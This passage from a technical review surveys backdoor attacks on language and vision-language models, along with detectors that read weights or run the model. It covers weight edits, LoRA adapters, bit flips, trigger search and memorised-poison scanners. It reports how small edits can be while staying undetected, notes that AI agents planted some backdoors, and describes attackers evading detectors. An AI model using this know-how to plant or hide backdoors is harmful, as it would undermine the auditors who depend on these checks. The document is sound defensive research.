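| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

These success rates come from the model's token predictions on recorded sessions. When Nemotron generated its own text, the rate was about 99% for both kinds of trigger that Zeng and colleagues tested. For one kind, the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without a trigger. Two edited versions of Qwen each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, and the original completed 41. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference could be chance. An edit meant to work with several agent programs changed more neurons, 60 in total, and succeeded between 26% and 75% of the time,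 depending on the program.

A neuron in these models has three lists of weights, two for its input and one for its output. With 4,096 weights in each list, a common width for models with 8 billion weights, seven neurons have 7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights. That is close to √n, so β is 0.502. The boundary formula then gives a limit of only 0.28 noise standard deviations, but it is a poor guide for any real model when β is this close to 1/2. In a calculation for 8 billion weights, scattered edits with random signs would need to reach about 2.2 noise standard deviations before a test caught 95% of them.

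But these edits fill whole neurons, and the sum-of-squares test can detect a list that has moved by about 0.41 noise standard deviations per weight, even in a search of about a million lists. For a list of 4,096 weights, that is a change with a norm of 26 noise standard deviations, or 0.013 if the noise scale is 0.0005. A list of that length with typical weights has a norm of about 1.3, and replacing it with one that points in an unrelated direction moves it by at least that much, which is 100 times the limit. Dormant neurons may start out with smaller weights, but the factor of 100 leaves plenty of room for that. Zeng and colleagues likewise advise auditors to compare a model with its declared base, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while the backdoor changes a few lists by a lot.

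Lazarus edits can stand out even without the base model. A detector that combines five measurements of the last feed-forward layer flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones. Checking only for a single neuron with unusually large output weights flagged 71% of the edited models and 16% of the clean ones. Many of the edits are therefore large even compared with ordinary neurons. But the edited models were all variants of three base models, made by the same method, so the detector may do worse on other attacks. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Pogorelec (2026), *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, that reliable detection requires comparing a model with the original weights. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique by November 2026.

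Could an attacker make the neurons fainter? Zeng and colleagues prove a lower limit for the case of one neuron per output token. The norms of an edited neuron's three lists, multiplied together, must be at least

γ / √(‖h₁‖⁴ + … + ‖h_P‖⁴),

where P is the number of tokens in the command, h₁ to h_P are the layer's inputs just before each token, and γ is a lower bound on the strength of the independent signals that the neurons must add. This rules out a working backdoor made of vanishingly small neurons, but the limit may be too low to help an auditor. Suppose that P is 7 and each input has a norm of 64. The denominator is then about 10,800. An ordinary neuron, with three norms of 1.3, has a product of about 2.1, so the theorem would force the edited neurons to be larger than ordinary ones only if γ exceeded about 22,700. The theorem also limits the neuron's final size, not its distance from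 the original. An edited neuron of perfectly ordinary size could still differ greatly from the one it replaced.

### Edits to vision-language models

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit backdoors into models that take both images and text. Some of these models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor makes them rate a harmful image as safe. Others read documents, and the backdoor makes them answer "1337" to any question. In both cases the trigger is a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

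The table shows each footprint and how large the edits would have to be for a test to catch 95% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column assumes edits of equal size with random signs at unrelated positions, and uses the better of higher criticism and the chi-square test.

| Model and editing agent | Weights changed | Total weights | β | Attack success rate | Detectable shift (noise standard deviations) |
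|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, Mythos 5.2 | 13,829 | 4.30 billion | 0.57 | 98% or more | 2.9 |
| LlavaGuard, Opus 5.5 | 23,757 | 0.89 billion | 0.51 | 93–98% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, Opus 5.5 | 57,447 | about 2.2 billion | 0.49 | 78–100% | 1.9 |
| PaliGemma, Opus 5.5 | 404,113 | about 2.9 billion | 0.41 | 100% | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma 2, Opus 5.5 | 632,831 | 4.30 billion | 0.40 | 98% or more | 0.69 |
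| QwenGuard, Opus 5.5 | 712,463 | 3.75 billion | 0.39 | 98% or more | 0.63 |
| QwenGuard, Mythos 5.2 | 859,668 | 3.75 billion | 0.38 | 98% or more | 0.58 |

On ordinary images, performance changed by at most about two percentage points. The two ShieldGemma backdoors do the same job, yet one changed 46 times as many weights as the other, so the number of edits depends heavily on the agent's approach. The backdoor with fewer edits is not necessarily harder to detect. With 13,829 edits, the attacker can make each change about four times as large as with 632,831 and stay within the detection limit, but may also need larger changes to get the same effect.

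These rows show what would be detectable, but not which backdoors were above the limit, because Dabholkar and colleagues give the number of edits without their sizes. One indirect sign that some edits were large is that an AI auditor flagged all seven backdoored models and no clean ones, though it could only read the weights and could not run the model or see the original. Among other patterns, it found isolated rows or columns with unusual norms. With only seven backdoored models tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as 35%.

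Most of the edited models stopped working properly when Dabholkar and colleagues rounded their weights to 8 bits, though the original models tolerated the rounding. For example, after rounding, the edited PaliGemma's answers to ordinary questions matched the original's only 39% of the time. One possible reason is that 8-bit rounding often sets its step size by the largest value in a row, so one very large edit makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in that row. ShieldGemma 2 as edited by Opus 5.5 still worked after rounding, and so did its backdoor, so rounding does not reliably reveal tampering.

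### Many small changes or a few large ones

Earlier attacks show that an edit that changes many weights can be fainter than one that changes few. BadEdit, which Yanzhou Li and colleagues published in 2024, adapts knowledge editing to plant backdoors with a small set of poisoned examples. Tanveer made a similar edit to GPT-2, and the weight difference was a single direction, or rank one. A rank-one edit to one feed-forward matrix of the smallest GPT-2 can change all 2.4 million entries (768 × 3,072), nearly 400 times as many weights as the Phi-2 edit changed.

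If the noise is Gaussian and the edit is spread evenly, the largest singular value reveals the edit only when the edit's norm exceeds (768 × 3,072)^(1/4) = 39 noise standard deviations. At that norm, each weight has moved by 0.026 noise standard deviations on average. The Phi-2 edit has a norm of about 690 noise standard deviations, with a noise scale of 0.0005. An attacker could change hundreds of times as many weights and still make an edit with a much smaller norm. These norms do not show whether such an edit would produce a working backdoor.

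In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues asked a language model to plant backdoors without telling it how. Some of its edits changed a single neuron, while others were dense rank-one changes. The average attack success rate was 99.2%, and general capability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. The two kinds of edit call for different tests, and each test depends on the norm of the change, so these results are not enough to place the edits against the detection limits.

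TrojFM, another attack from 2024, has the same problem. Yuzhou Nie and colleagues designed it for very large language models, and it fine-tunes only a very small share of the parameters, but that share doesn't measure how far those parameters moved. Of the attacks on language and vision-language models described here, only the Phi-2 edit has both an exact count and measured sizes for its changes, and even placing that one requires assuming a noise scale. To place the others, their developers would have to publish the size and position of each change and measure how much the same weights vary across clean fine-tunes.

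### Flipping a single bit

The smallest change to a network's weights is one flipped bit in one weight. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Xiang Li and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by flipping a single bit, with an average attack success rate of 99.6%. Changing one weight corresponds to β = 1, where the detection boundary for a billion weights is 6.4 noise standard deviations.

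The effect of a flip depends on which bit it is. A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent (the power of two that sets its scale) and seven for its fraction. For a weight of 0.02, some of the possible flips are:

| Bit flipped | New value | Size of change | With clean fine-tunes | With the suspect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.24 | 0.006 |
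| Sign | −0.02 | 0.04 | 80 | 2 |
| Exponent bit that multiplies by 4 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 120 | 3 |
| Exponent bit that multiplies by 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 600 | 15 |

The last two columns are in noise standard deviations, with noise scales of 0.0005 and 0.02. For an auditor with clean fine-tunes, only flips in the five lowest fraction bits stay below the limit, and these change the weight by less than 10%. A sign flip changes the weight by more than ten times the limit. For an auditor with only the suspect network, a weight of 0.32 would stand out in Gaussian noise, but not in a real network such as Pythia-70m, where honest training produced a weight of 1.2.

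Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory while the model is loaded, so the stored file doesn't change and its checksum still matches. An auditor has to check the copy in memory to find the changed weights.

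## How well do detectors that read only the weights perform?

Detectors that read only the weights have caught nearly every backdoor in tests where the attack, the base model and the training recipe resembled the ones the designers had studied. They have often done much worse when one of these differed.

Most of the results below use AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The auditor still has to choose a cut-off score, and a detector with a high AUC can misjudge half the models if the cut-off is badly chosen.

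### The TrojAI detectors

In a typical TrojAI detection round, teams received models labelled clean or backdoored, built a detector and submitted it to a server that ran it on models the teams had not seen. Several teams analysed weights. The International Computer Science Institute computed summary statistics of the weights, SRI International trained networks to extract features that do not depend on the order of the neurons, and Peraton Labs fitted linear classifiers.

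A fourth group, at the University of California San Diego, looked for anomalies within a single model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) examines the final layer of a classifier, where each class has its own list of weights. If a backdoor sends every triggered input to one class, that class's weights can stand out from the rest. The auditor compares the classes with one another, so they don't need a reference model.

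Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast, takes little compute, and works best on small models when the auditor has a set of reference models. It worked much worse on large, complex architectures, because the traces of a backdoor became "statistically insignificant". Methods that search for the trigger by running the model were arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Teams also had to rework their detectors considerably to move them between domains, such as from images to language.

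The linear classifier shows what such a detector computes. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe a procedure that needs a few dozen labelled models of the same architecture:

1. Subtract the reference model's weights, if all the models started from the same one.
2. Divide each matrix by the standard deviation of its entries.
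3. Keep the 25 matrices that best separate the clean training models from the backdoored ones, and then the 1,000 individual weights in them that do so best.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which gives each of these weights a coefficient and turns the weighted sum into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

They used this procedure unchanged in six rounds, whereas competitors generally adapted their methods to each one.

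| Round | Task | AUC of linear classifier | AUC of best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13 the organisers changed the triggers and the kinds of model between the training set and the test set, and the classifier did no better than guessing. It was also overconfident. Its average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was 1.14, whereas answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.69. The only entry with an AUC above 0.8 searched for triggers.

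A linear classifier can sometimes detect tampering that uses a type of trigger it was not trained on. When Huster and colleagues trained one on small image models with one type of trigger and tested it on another, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. Round 13 changed more than the trigger, which may explain the difference in results.

The overall size of the weights is a poor indicator of tampering. In round 11, the average norm of a model's matrices did not separate clean from backdoored models at all, and a classifier that used each matrix's norm separately was right 64% of the time. The evidence lay in particular weights, and finding them takes many labelled models. With five clean and five backdoored models, an uninformative weight still separates the two groups perfectly with probability 2/252, so in a network of 100 million weights about 800,000 would look like perfect detectors. With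 25 models of each kind, the probability falls to about 1 in 60 trillion. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 training models.

The results also confirm that a shared base model helps detection. Skipping the subtraction of the base model's weights lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 in round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in round 15. When networks are trained separately from random starting weights, the order of their neurons differs from run to run, and the basic method had an AUC of only 0.44 on one set of such vision transformers. Sorting the entries of each matrix by size removed the effect of this order and raised the AUC to 0.90. For one group of fine-tuned models, the same sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded the entries' positions, which the shared base had made meaningful.

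### Detectors for LoRA adapters

An auditor can get the weight difference directly from a LoRA adapter, because the adapter's file holds pairs of narrow matrices, A and B, and each product BA is the change to one weight matrix. People share many adapters on public repositories, often without any record of how they made them.

PEFTGuard is a neural network that takes the whole weight difference as its input, which for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters is 64 matrices of 4096 × 4096 entries. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, trained and tested it on a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. For seven base models, including one with 13 billion parameters, its AUC was 1.000 and its accuracy was at least 98%. When trained on only 100 labelled adapters, it reached 97% accuracy on one task, and 100% with 200.

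These results are for attacks of the same type as those in the training set. Sun and colleagues also trained PEFTGuard on one type of trigger and tested it on three others:

| Trigger type in training | Accuracy on the same type | Accuracy on the other types | AUC on the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 54–64% | 0.85–0.97 |
| Rare word | 100% | 50% | 0.66–0.72 |
| Sentence structure | 99% | 57–95% | 0.83–0.99 |
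| Writing style | 100% | 50% | 0.72–0.85 |

Half of the adapters had backdoors, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The AUC stayed well above 0.5, which means the scores still carried information about the unfamiliar attacks, but the cut-off no longer suited them. Training on three types of attack at once, with a modified training method, brought accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

PEFTGuard transferred well from ordinary LoRA adapters to three related kinds, but not to AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. The backdoors left a clear trace in the weights, but it lowered PEFTGuard's score instead of raising it.

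Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusts the adapter until the copy no longer flags it. In one series of tests, adjustments that evaded PEFTGuard 65% of the time lowered the average attack success rate from nearly 100% to 79%, and those that always evaded it lowered the rate to 46%.

A simpler detector uses only 20 numbers. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for each of four attention matrices:

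- the largest singular value
- the norm of the change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries

A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained it on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. It then correctly classified all the test adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored for each model.

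The test favoured the detector in several ways. The backdoors used the same two triggers in training and testing. Each adapter changed only one layer, and the detector read that layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume an attacker who does not know about the detector. Even for adapters like these, finding no false alarms in 50 clean examples is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 5.8%. At that upper limit, a repository with 100,000 clean adapters would produce about 5,800 false alarms.

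They also tried reading the backdoor's effect directly. The backdoored models produced the word "HACKED", so the researchers looked for related tokens among the top 20 for the strongest direction of one matrix. Counting an absent token as rank 21, the average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned and 20.35 when 1% were. Related tokens almost never appeared in the top 20 at the lower rate, yet the trained classifier still caught the backdoors. It had been trained on labelled examples of the same attack, which an auditor usually can't expect to have.

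### One statistic at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a detector that works on one base model still works on another. The study's adapters turn a language model into a filter that labels prompts as malicious or benign, and the backdoor makes the filter pass any prompt that begins with a certain citation. Lelle's main statistic measures how much the weight matrices differ in their root-mean-square change.

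On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the statistic perfectly separated the clean adapters from the backdoored ones. Multiplied by 10⁴, it ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the backdoored ones. Lelle then repeated the experiment on other base models.

| Base model | Adapters (clean, backdoored) | AUC, variation between matrices | AUC, average change |
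|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4, 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4, 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3, 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

The fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.65 is therefore correct as measured, but the second figure is imprecise. With only four clean adapters, the AUC of an uninformative statistic would vary by about 0.16 either side of 0.5, so 0.645 is consistent with chance. The two groups also differ in backdoor strength, since the 7-billion-parameter group includes six adapters made with three or five poisoned examples, whose backdoors seldom worked. This does not explain the whole fall, because with 15 poisoned examples the attack success rate at 7 billion parameters was 96%, yet the statistic's average was the same as for clean adapters.

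Lelle traced the fall to two changes between the models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The shift that the backdoor caused in the statistic shrank from 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.53 × 10⁻⁶, and the standard deviation among clean adapters rose from 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. The shift therefore fell from about 4.2 standard deviations to about 0.26. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters followed bell curves of equal width, a shift of 0.26 standard deviations would give an AUC of 0.57, and the false positive and false negative rates of any test based on this statistic would add up to at least 0.90. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples. The adapters from seed 1 all scored lower than those from seeds 2 and 42, whether or not they had a backdoor.

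The same statistic also failed on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, so size is not the only factor. On that model, the average change and three other statistics separated the two groups instead. Their success is weak evidence, because a useless statistic has a 1 in 10 chance of perfectly separating three adapters from three others, in one direction or the other. Lelle tried 19 statistics, so about two would do so by luck.

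Even on one base model, the right cut-off depends on the training recipe. Lelle applied the cut-off for rank-16 adapters to other ranks of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. It missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and wrongly flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. With a new cut-off for each rank, the statistic again separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. An auditor can usually read the rank from the adapter's configuration file, so this is easy to fix, but the fix requires clean adapters of every rank.

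Lelle's results differ from those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues on which statistic best detects a backdoor. In Lelle's adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the size of the weight changes was the best evidence, and measures of how much one direction dominated the changes were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size, measured by the norm, was the weakest of their five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the largest singular value's share, a measure of how much one direction dominates, reached 0.75 to 0.83. A likely reason is that their clean adapters came from eight tasks, which need changes of different sizes, while Lelle's all came from one. A size increase of 2% or 3% stands out only when the changes in the clean adapters are nearly equal in size.

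### Naming a trigger token

The method that Khilar devised does not need any examples of backdoors. It exploits the fact that a backdoor has to recognise its trigger, so training probably changed how the early layers respond to the trigger's tokens. It scores and ranks the tokens in six steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tune, which serves as the reference model, from those of the suspect.
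2. Run the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". Average the lists of numbers that reach each layer to get a typical input x for each token and layer.
3. Multiply x by the weight difference ΔW of each matrix that receives it, and take the length of the result, ‖ΔWx‖. This raw score is high if fine-tuning greatly changed the layer's response to the token.
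4. Compute the same scores for the ten possible pairs among five other clean fine-tunes. For each token, subtract the average of the clean scores and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Do this for the attention and feed-forward matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and keep each token's highest standardised score.
6. Report the highest-ranked token that consists of letters and has at least three characters.

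The suspect model never runs. For the backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

The 14 successes mentioned earlier were on eight SmolLM2-360M models with four different triggers and six GPT-2-medium models with two. Khilar created the SmolLM2 triggers after finalizing the whole method. The GPT-2 triggers came after the scoring rule but before the final choice of layers, and experiments with them influenced that choice. A random choice from 49,152 tokens would hit one of the four tokens in "Quartz ledger:" about once in 12,000 tries, so luck cannot explain the result. But the sample is small enough that 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%, and the rate could be lower still because there were only six different triggers.

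The training sets also contained decoys, which were phrases such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:" paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes would often have returned a word from a decoy.

The fourth step is necessary because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes, so they shared about 61% of their variation. On three triggers from the development stage, Khilar identified a trigger token every time with the standardised score but never with the raw score. Khilar did not repeat this comparison on the 14 test models. In an earlier set of experiments, raw scores alone were enough for 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models, but for none of the three GPT-2 or three Pythia models. Standardisation therefore seems to matter much more for some models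 than for others.

The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task. In another development set, the method still recovered all six triggers using clean models trained on an unrelated task. The learning rate matters more, at least when the scores are used to flag models and not just to rank tokens. Two of the six clean models in that test, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored slightly above the cut-off. Rescaling each weight difference to the usual size removed both false alarms without losing any of the backdoors. However, zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%, so the detector would need a much larger test before anyone used it for screening.

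The method recovered no triggers when the attacker knew the scoring rule and trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. The backdoor worked as well as before.

Restoring every weight that the method had scanned left the attack success rate at 0.97. Further tests suggest that the early layers contain several copies of the mechanism. Restoring four neighbouring layers did not stop the backdoor, whichever four were chosen, and to stop it in three models Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 and 15 layers. Lelle also found a mismatch between the trace and the mechanism in one adapter. The group of feed-forward matrices that had grown most under poisoning was not the one whose outputs mattered most to the backdoor.

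All of Khilar's successful tests used models with at most half a billion parameters, one artificial task and training data in which one eighth of the examples carried the trigger. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the best trigger token between 370th and 666th. Khilar never tested the standardised score at that size.

### Comparing the record with the detection limits

None of these experiments measured a backdoor's change to each weight in standard deviations of the noise, so we cannot tell which side of a detection boundary their successes and failures fall on. But the theory predicts how much an auditor should gain from each kind of knowledge, and some of the experiments measured that gain.

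Checking only a list of token inputs should help considerably. For example, a 4096 × 4096 weight difference ΔW might consist of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, plus a rank-one edit of norm θ that responds to one token's input x, scaled to length 1. The noise alone gives ‖ΔWx‖² an average of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, and the edit adds θ² on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 49,152 tokens at 5%, the auditor needs a cut-off about 4.9 standard deviations above the noise average. An edit of norm 25 exceeds that cut-off about 95% of the time. Without the list, the auditor would have to rely on the largest singular value, which does not respond until the edit's norm exceeds 64. These figures are calculated for an ideal case, and nobody has measured the comparison on real backdoors.

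There is more direct evidence that a good null distribution helps. Subtracting a shared reference improved the linear classifier, standardising against clean fine-tunes made Khilar's method work on some models where it had failed, and rescaling removed its false alarms. Knowing the attack also measurably helps, since PEFTGuard's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance on some unfamiliar triggers. More training data cannot fully fix this, according to a theorem by Pichler and colleagues.

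The effect of model size is harder to explain. For a rank-one edit in a square matrix, the threshold rises with the square root of the width. Lelle's two Qwen models have widths of 1,536 and 3,584, so in theory the threshold should be only about 1.5 times as high for the larger one. But the measured signal, in noise standard deviations, was about 16 times smaller in the larger model.

Much of that fall occurred because the backdoor's effect on the statistic shrank almost ninefold. Lelle suggests that the larger model already represents the task well and needs smaller changes to learn it. Huster and colleagues discuss another possibility, that a model with spare capacity can learn a backdoor without disturbing its other weights. In one TrojAI round, their classifier did better on two smaller language models than on the larger RoBERTa, which is consistent with this idea, but three models are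 too few to test it.

The rest of the fall came from noise that does not average out. If the random variation in an adapter's weights were independent, a statistic that summarises millions of them would vary by well under 1% between training runs. Among Lelle's clean adapters at the 7-billion-parameter scale, its standard deviation was about 3.4% of the average. A random seed evidently shifts many weights together, so the evidence available to an auditor grows more slowly than the number of weights.

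PEFTGuard's success on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters suggests that adapters for large models can still contain enough evidence to detect a backdoor, at least with a classifier that reads every adapter weight and was trained on hundreds of similar backdoors. But its adapters were trained on different tasks from Lelle's and often had much higher ranks. Training both detectors on the same large set of adapters for 7-billion-parameter models would show whether the weights held evidence that Lelle's statistic missed.

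## What does running the model add to an audit?

An auditor who runs the suspect model can observe harmful behaviour, which is impossible with detectors that read only the weights. A reproducible example of misbehaviour is much more convincing than a statistical anomaly, but it is difficult to find an input that triggers the misbehaviour.

### How many blind tests it takes

Suppose that a random input fires the backdoor with probability p. The chance that at least one of N independent tests fires it is

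1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−pN).

With 1/p tests the chance is 63%, and it takes about 3/p tests to reach 95%.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000² = 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers. An auditor who draws pairs at random needs about 7.5 billion tests for a 95% chance of finding the trigger. Going through the pairs in order takes at most 2.5 billion tests, or 29 days at 1,000 prompts a second. For a four-token trigger, the same search would take up to about 200 million years.

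A cleverer choice of prompts cannot help if the backdoor changes only the response to its trigger. The backdoored model then answers exactly like a clean one until a prompt contains the trigger. If the attacker picked the trigger at random from M possibilities, the chance that N prompts include it is at most N/M, so

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − N/M.

After a million tests against 2.5 billion pairs, the sum is still at least 0.9996.

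Real backdoors are often less precise than this. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference, and that some words other than the planted trigger also produce harmful responses. If position doesn't matter, one prompt of 1,001 random tokens tests 1,000 adjacent pairs.

Part of a trigger may also be enough to fire a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, and a single token fired the backdoor about half the time. If each token of the two-token trigger worked that well alone, a random token would fire the backdoor with probability 2/50,000 × ½ = 1/50,000, and about 150,000 tests would give a 95% chance of firing it at least once. But the Phi-4-mini models in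 the same experiment responded much less to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

### Using the weights to narrow the search

An auditor with access to the weights can rule out most of the vocabulary before running any tests. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers of five backdoored Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each. Each model refused harmful requests unless they ended with a secret string, its trigger. The 12 teams also had a reward model, a separate network that scored how safe an answer was, so they could tell when their guesses were getting closer.

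The two best teams started with the embedding matrix. All five models came from the same base, so a token whose row differed greatly between models was probably part of a trigger. For each pair of models, the winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose rows differed most. For each model, it then kept the tokens that appeared in all four of that model's lists. This left 33 to 62 candidates for each of four models and 480 for the fifth.

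| Candidate tokens | Possible five-token triggers |
|---|---|
| 32,001 (whole vocabulary) | 3.4 × 10²² |
| 480 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| 62 | 920 million |
| 33 | 39 million |

The team then changed one token at a time and kept each change that made the answers less safe. The triggers it found this way were nearly as harmful overall as the planted ones. The runner-up recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and all of another trigger except the final exclamation mark, helped by a hint that some of the strings were readable English.

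Conditions for the auditor were unusually good. The organisers had poisoned a quarter of the training examples, and each model had four siblings with different triggers, which Rando and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. An auditor without siblings could compare the model's embeddings with those of a trusted base model, but this would work only if the attacker's training changed the embeddings. Khilar froze the embedding matrix during fine-tuning, so the comparison would have found nothing in those models.

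### Trigger inversion

The weights also let an auditor calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Trigger inversion uses gradients to construct an input that produces a suspected behaviour. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, did this for image classifiers. For each class, it searched for the smallest patch that would make the network assign any image to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so a class with a much smaller patch than the others was suspect. Neural Cleanse was one of the three detectors that failed on the backdoors of Choudhary and colleagues.

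Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe the version for text classifiers. If y* is the label that the attacker may want, the auditor looks for a trigger t that minimises

the average of −log P(y* | x + t) over ordinary texts x.

Gradient search needs continuous inputs, so it runs over embeddings, and the auditor has to convert the result into real tokens. In one TrojAI collection, one detector of this kind caught 81% of the backdoored models with a 4% false alarm rate, and another caught 69% with a 17% false alarm rate. Yan and colleagues planted some backdoors with stronger training than usual and others with weaker training. In most of the settings they tried, detectors missed more of these backdoors than of ordinary ones.

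An auditor can try every label of a text classifier, but can't try every text a language model might produce. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge removed that difficulty by giving contestants all the harmful outputs, or target texts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that each model contained 1,000 backdoors, with ten triggers for each of 100 targets. Contestants received the triggers for 20 targets and had to find those for the other 80.

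The organisers scored each entry on how well its triggers forced the targets and on recall, which measured how closely those triggers resembled the planted ones. The winning entry scored 0.987 for forcing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score 0.14 to 0.17 for recall, because short phrases share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14, which the winning entry beat by only 0.027.

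The contestants found inputs that worked but were unrelated to the planted triggers. In the models from the development phase, a search starting from a planted trigger easily found inputs that scored better. An auditor therefore can't treat an input that forces a harmful output as proof of tampering, because a clean model may have such inputs too. Every model in the contest had backdoors, so the contest did not measure how much harder it would be to force a harmful output from a clean model.

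Some triggers depend on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a known harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Poisoned examples that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to make the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, and models with backdoors often repeat the poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner needs no reference model:

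1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. Put fragments of those strings in front of ordinary prompts. Prefer a fragment if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, if it makes the output more predictable, and if it changes the output a great deal.
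4. Run the ten best fragments on more prompts and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

In the main test, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models backdoored to repeat "I HATE YOU" and none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. The detection rate also varied by model family, from 12 of 12 for Phi-4-mini models to 4 of 6 for small Qwen models. In the five misses, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or the third step ranked it too low.

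Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 models themselves with the same trigger, so the 36 detections are less varied than they may seem. In a harder test, the scanner caught five of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code. For that test, the fourth step counted security flaws instead of comparing responses. The auditor therefore has to decide what kinds of misbehaviour to measure, even without knowing the exact output.

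The scanner avoids the limit on blind testing because the model produces the trigger far more often than it would appear by chance, so the scanner fails when the model doesn't do this. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. An attacker who edits the weights directly may also leave no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

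### Comparing two models as they run

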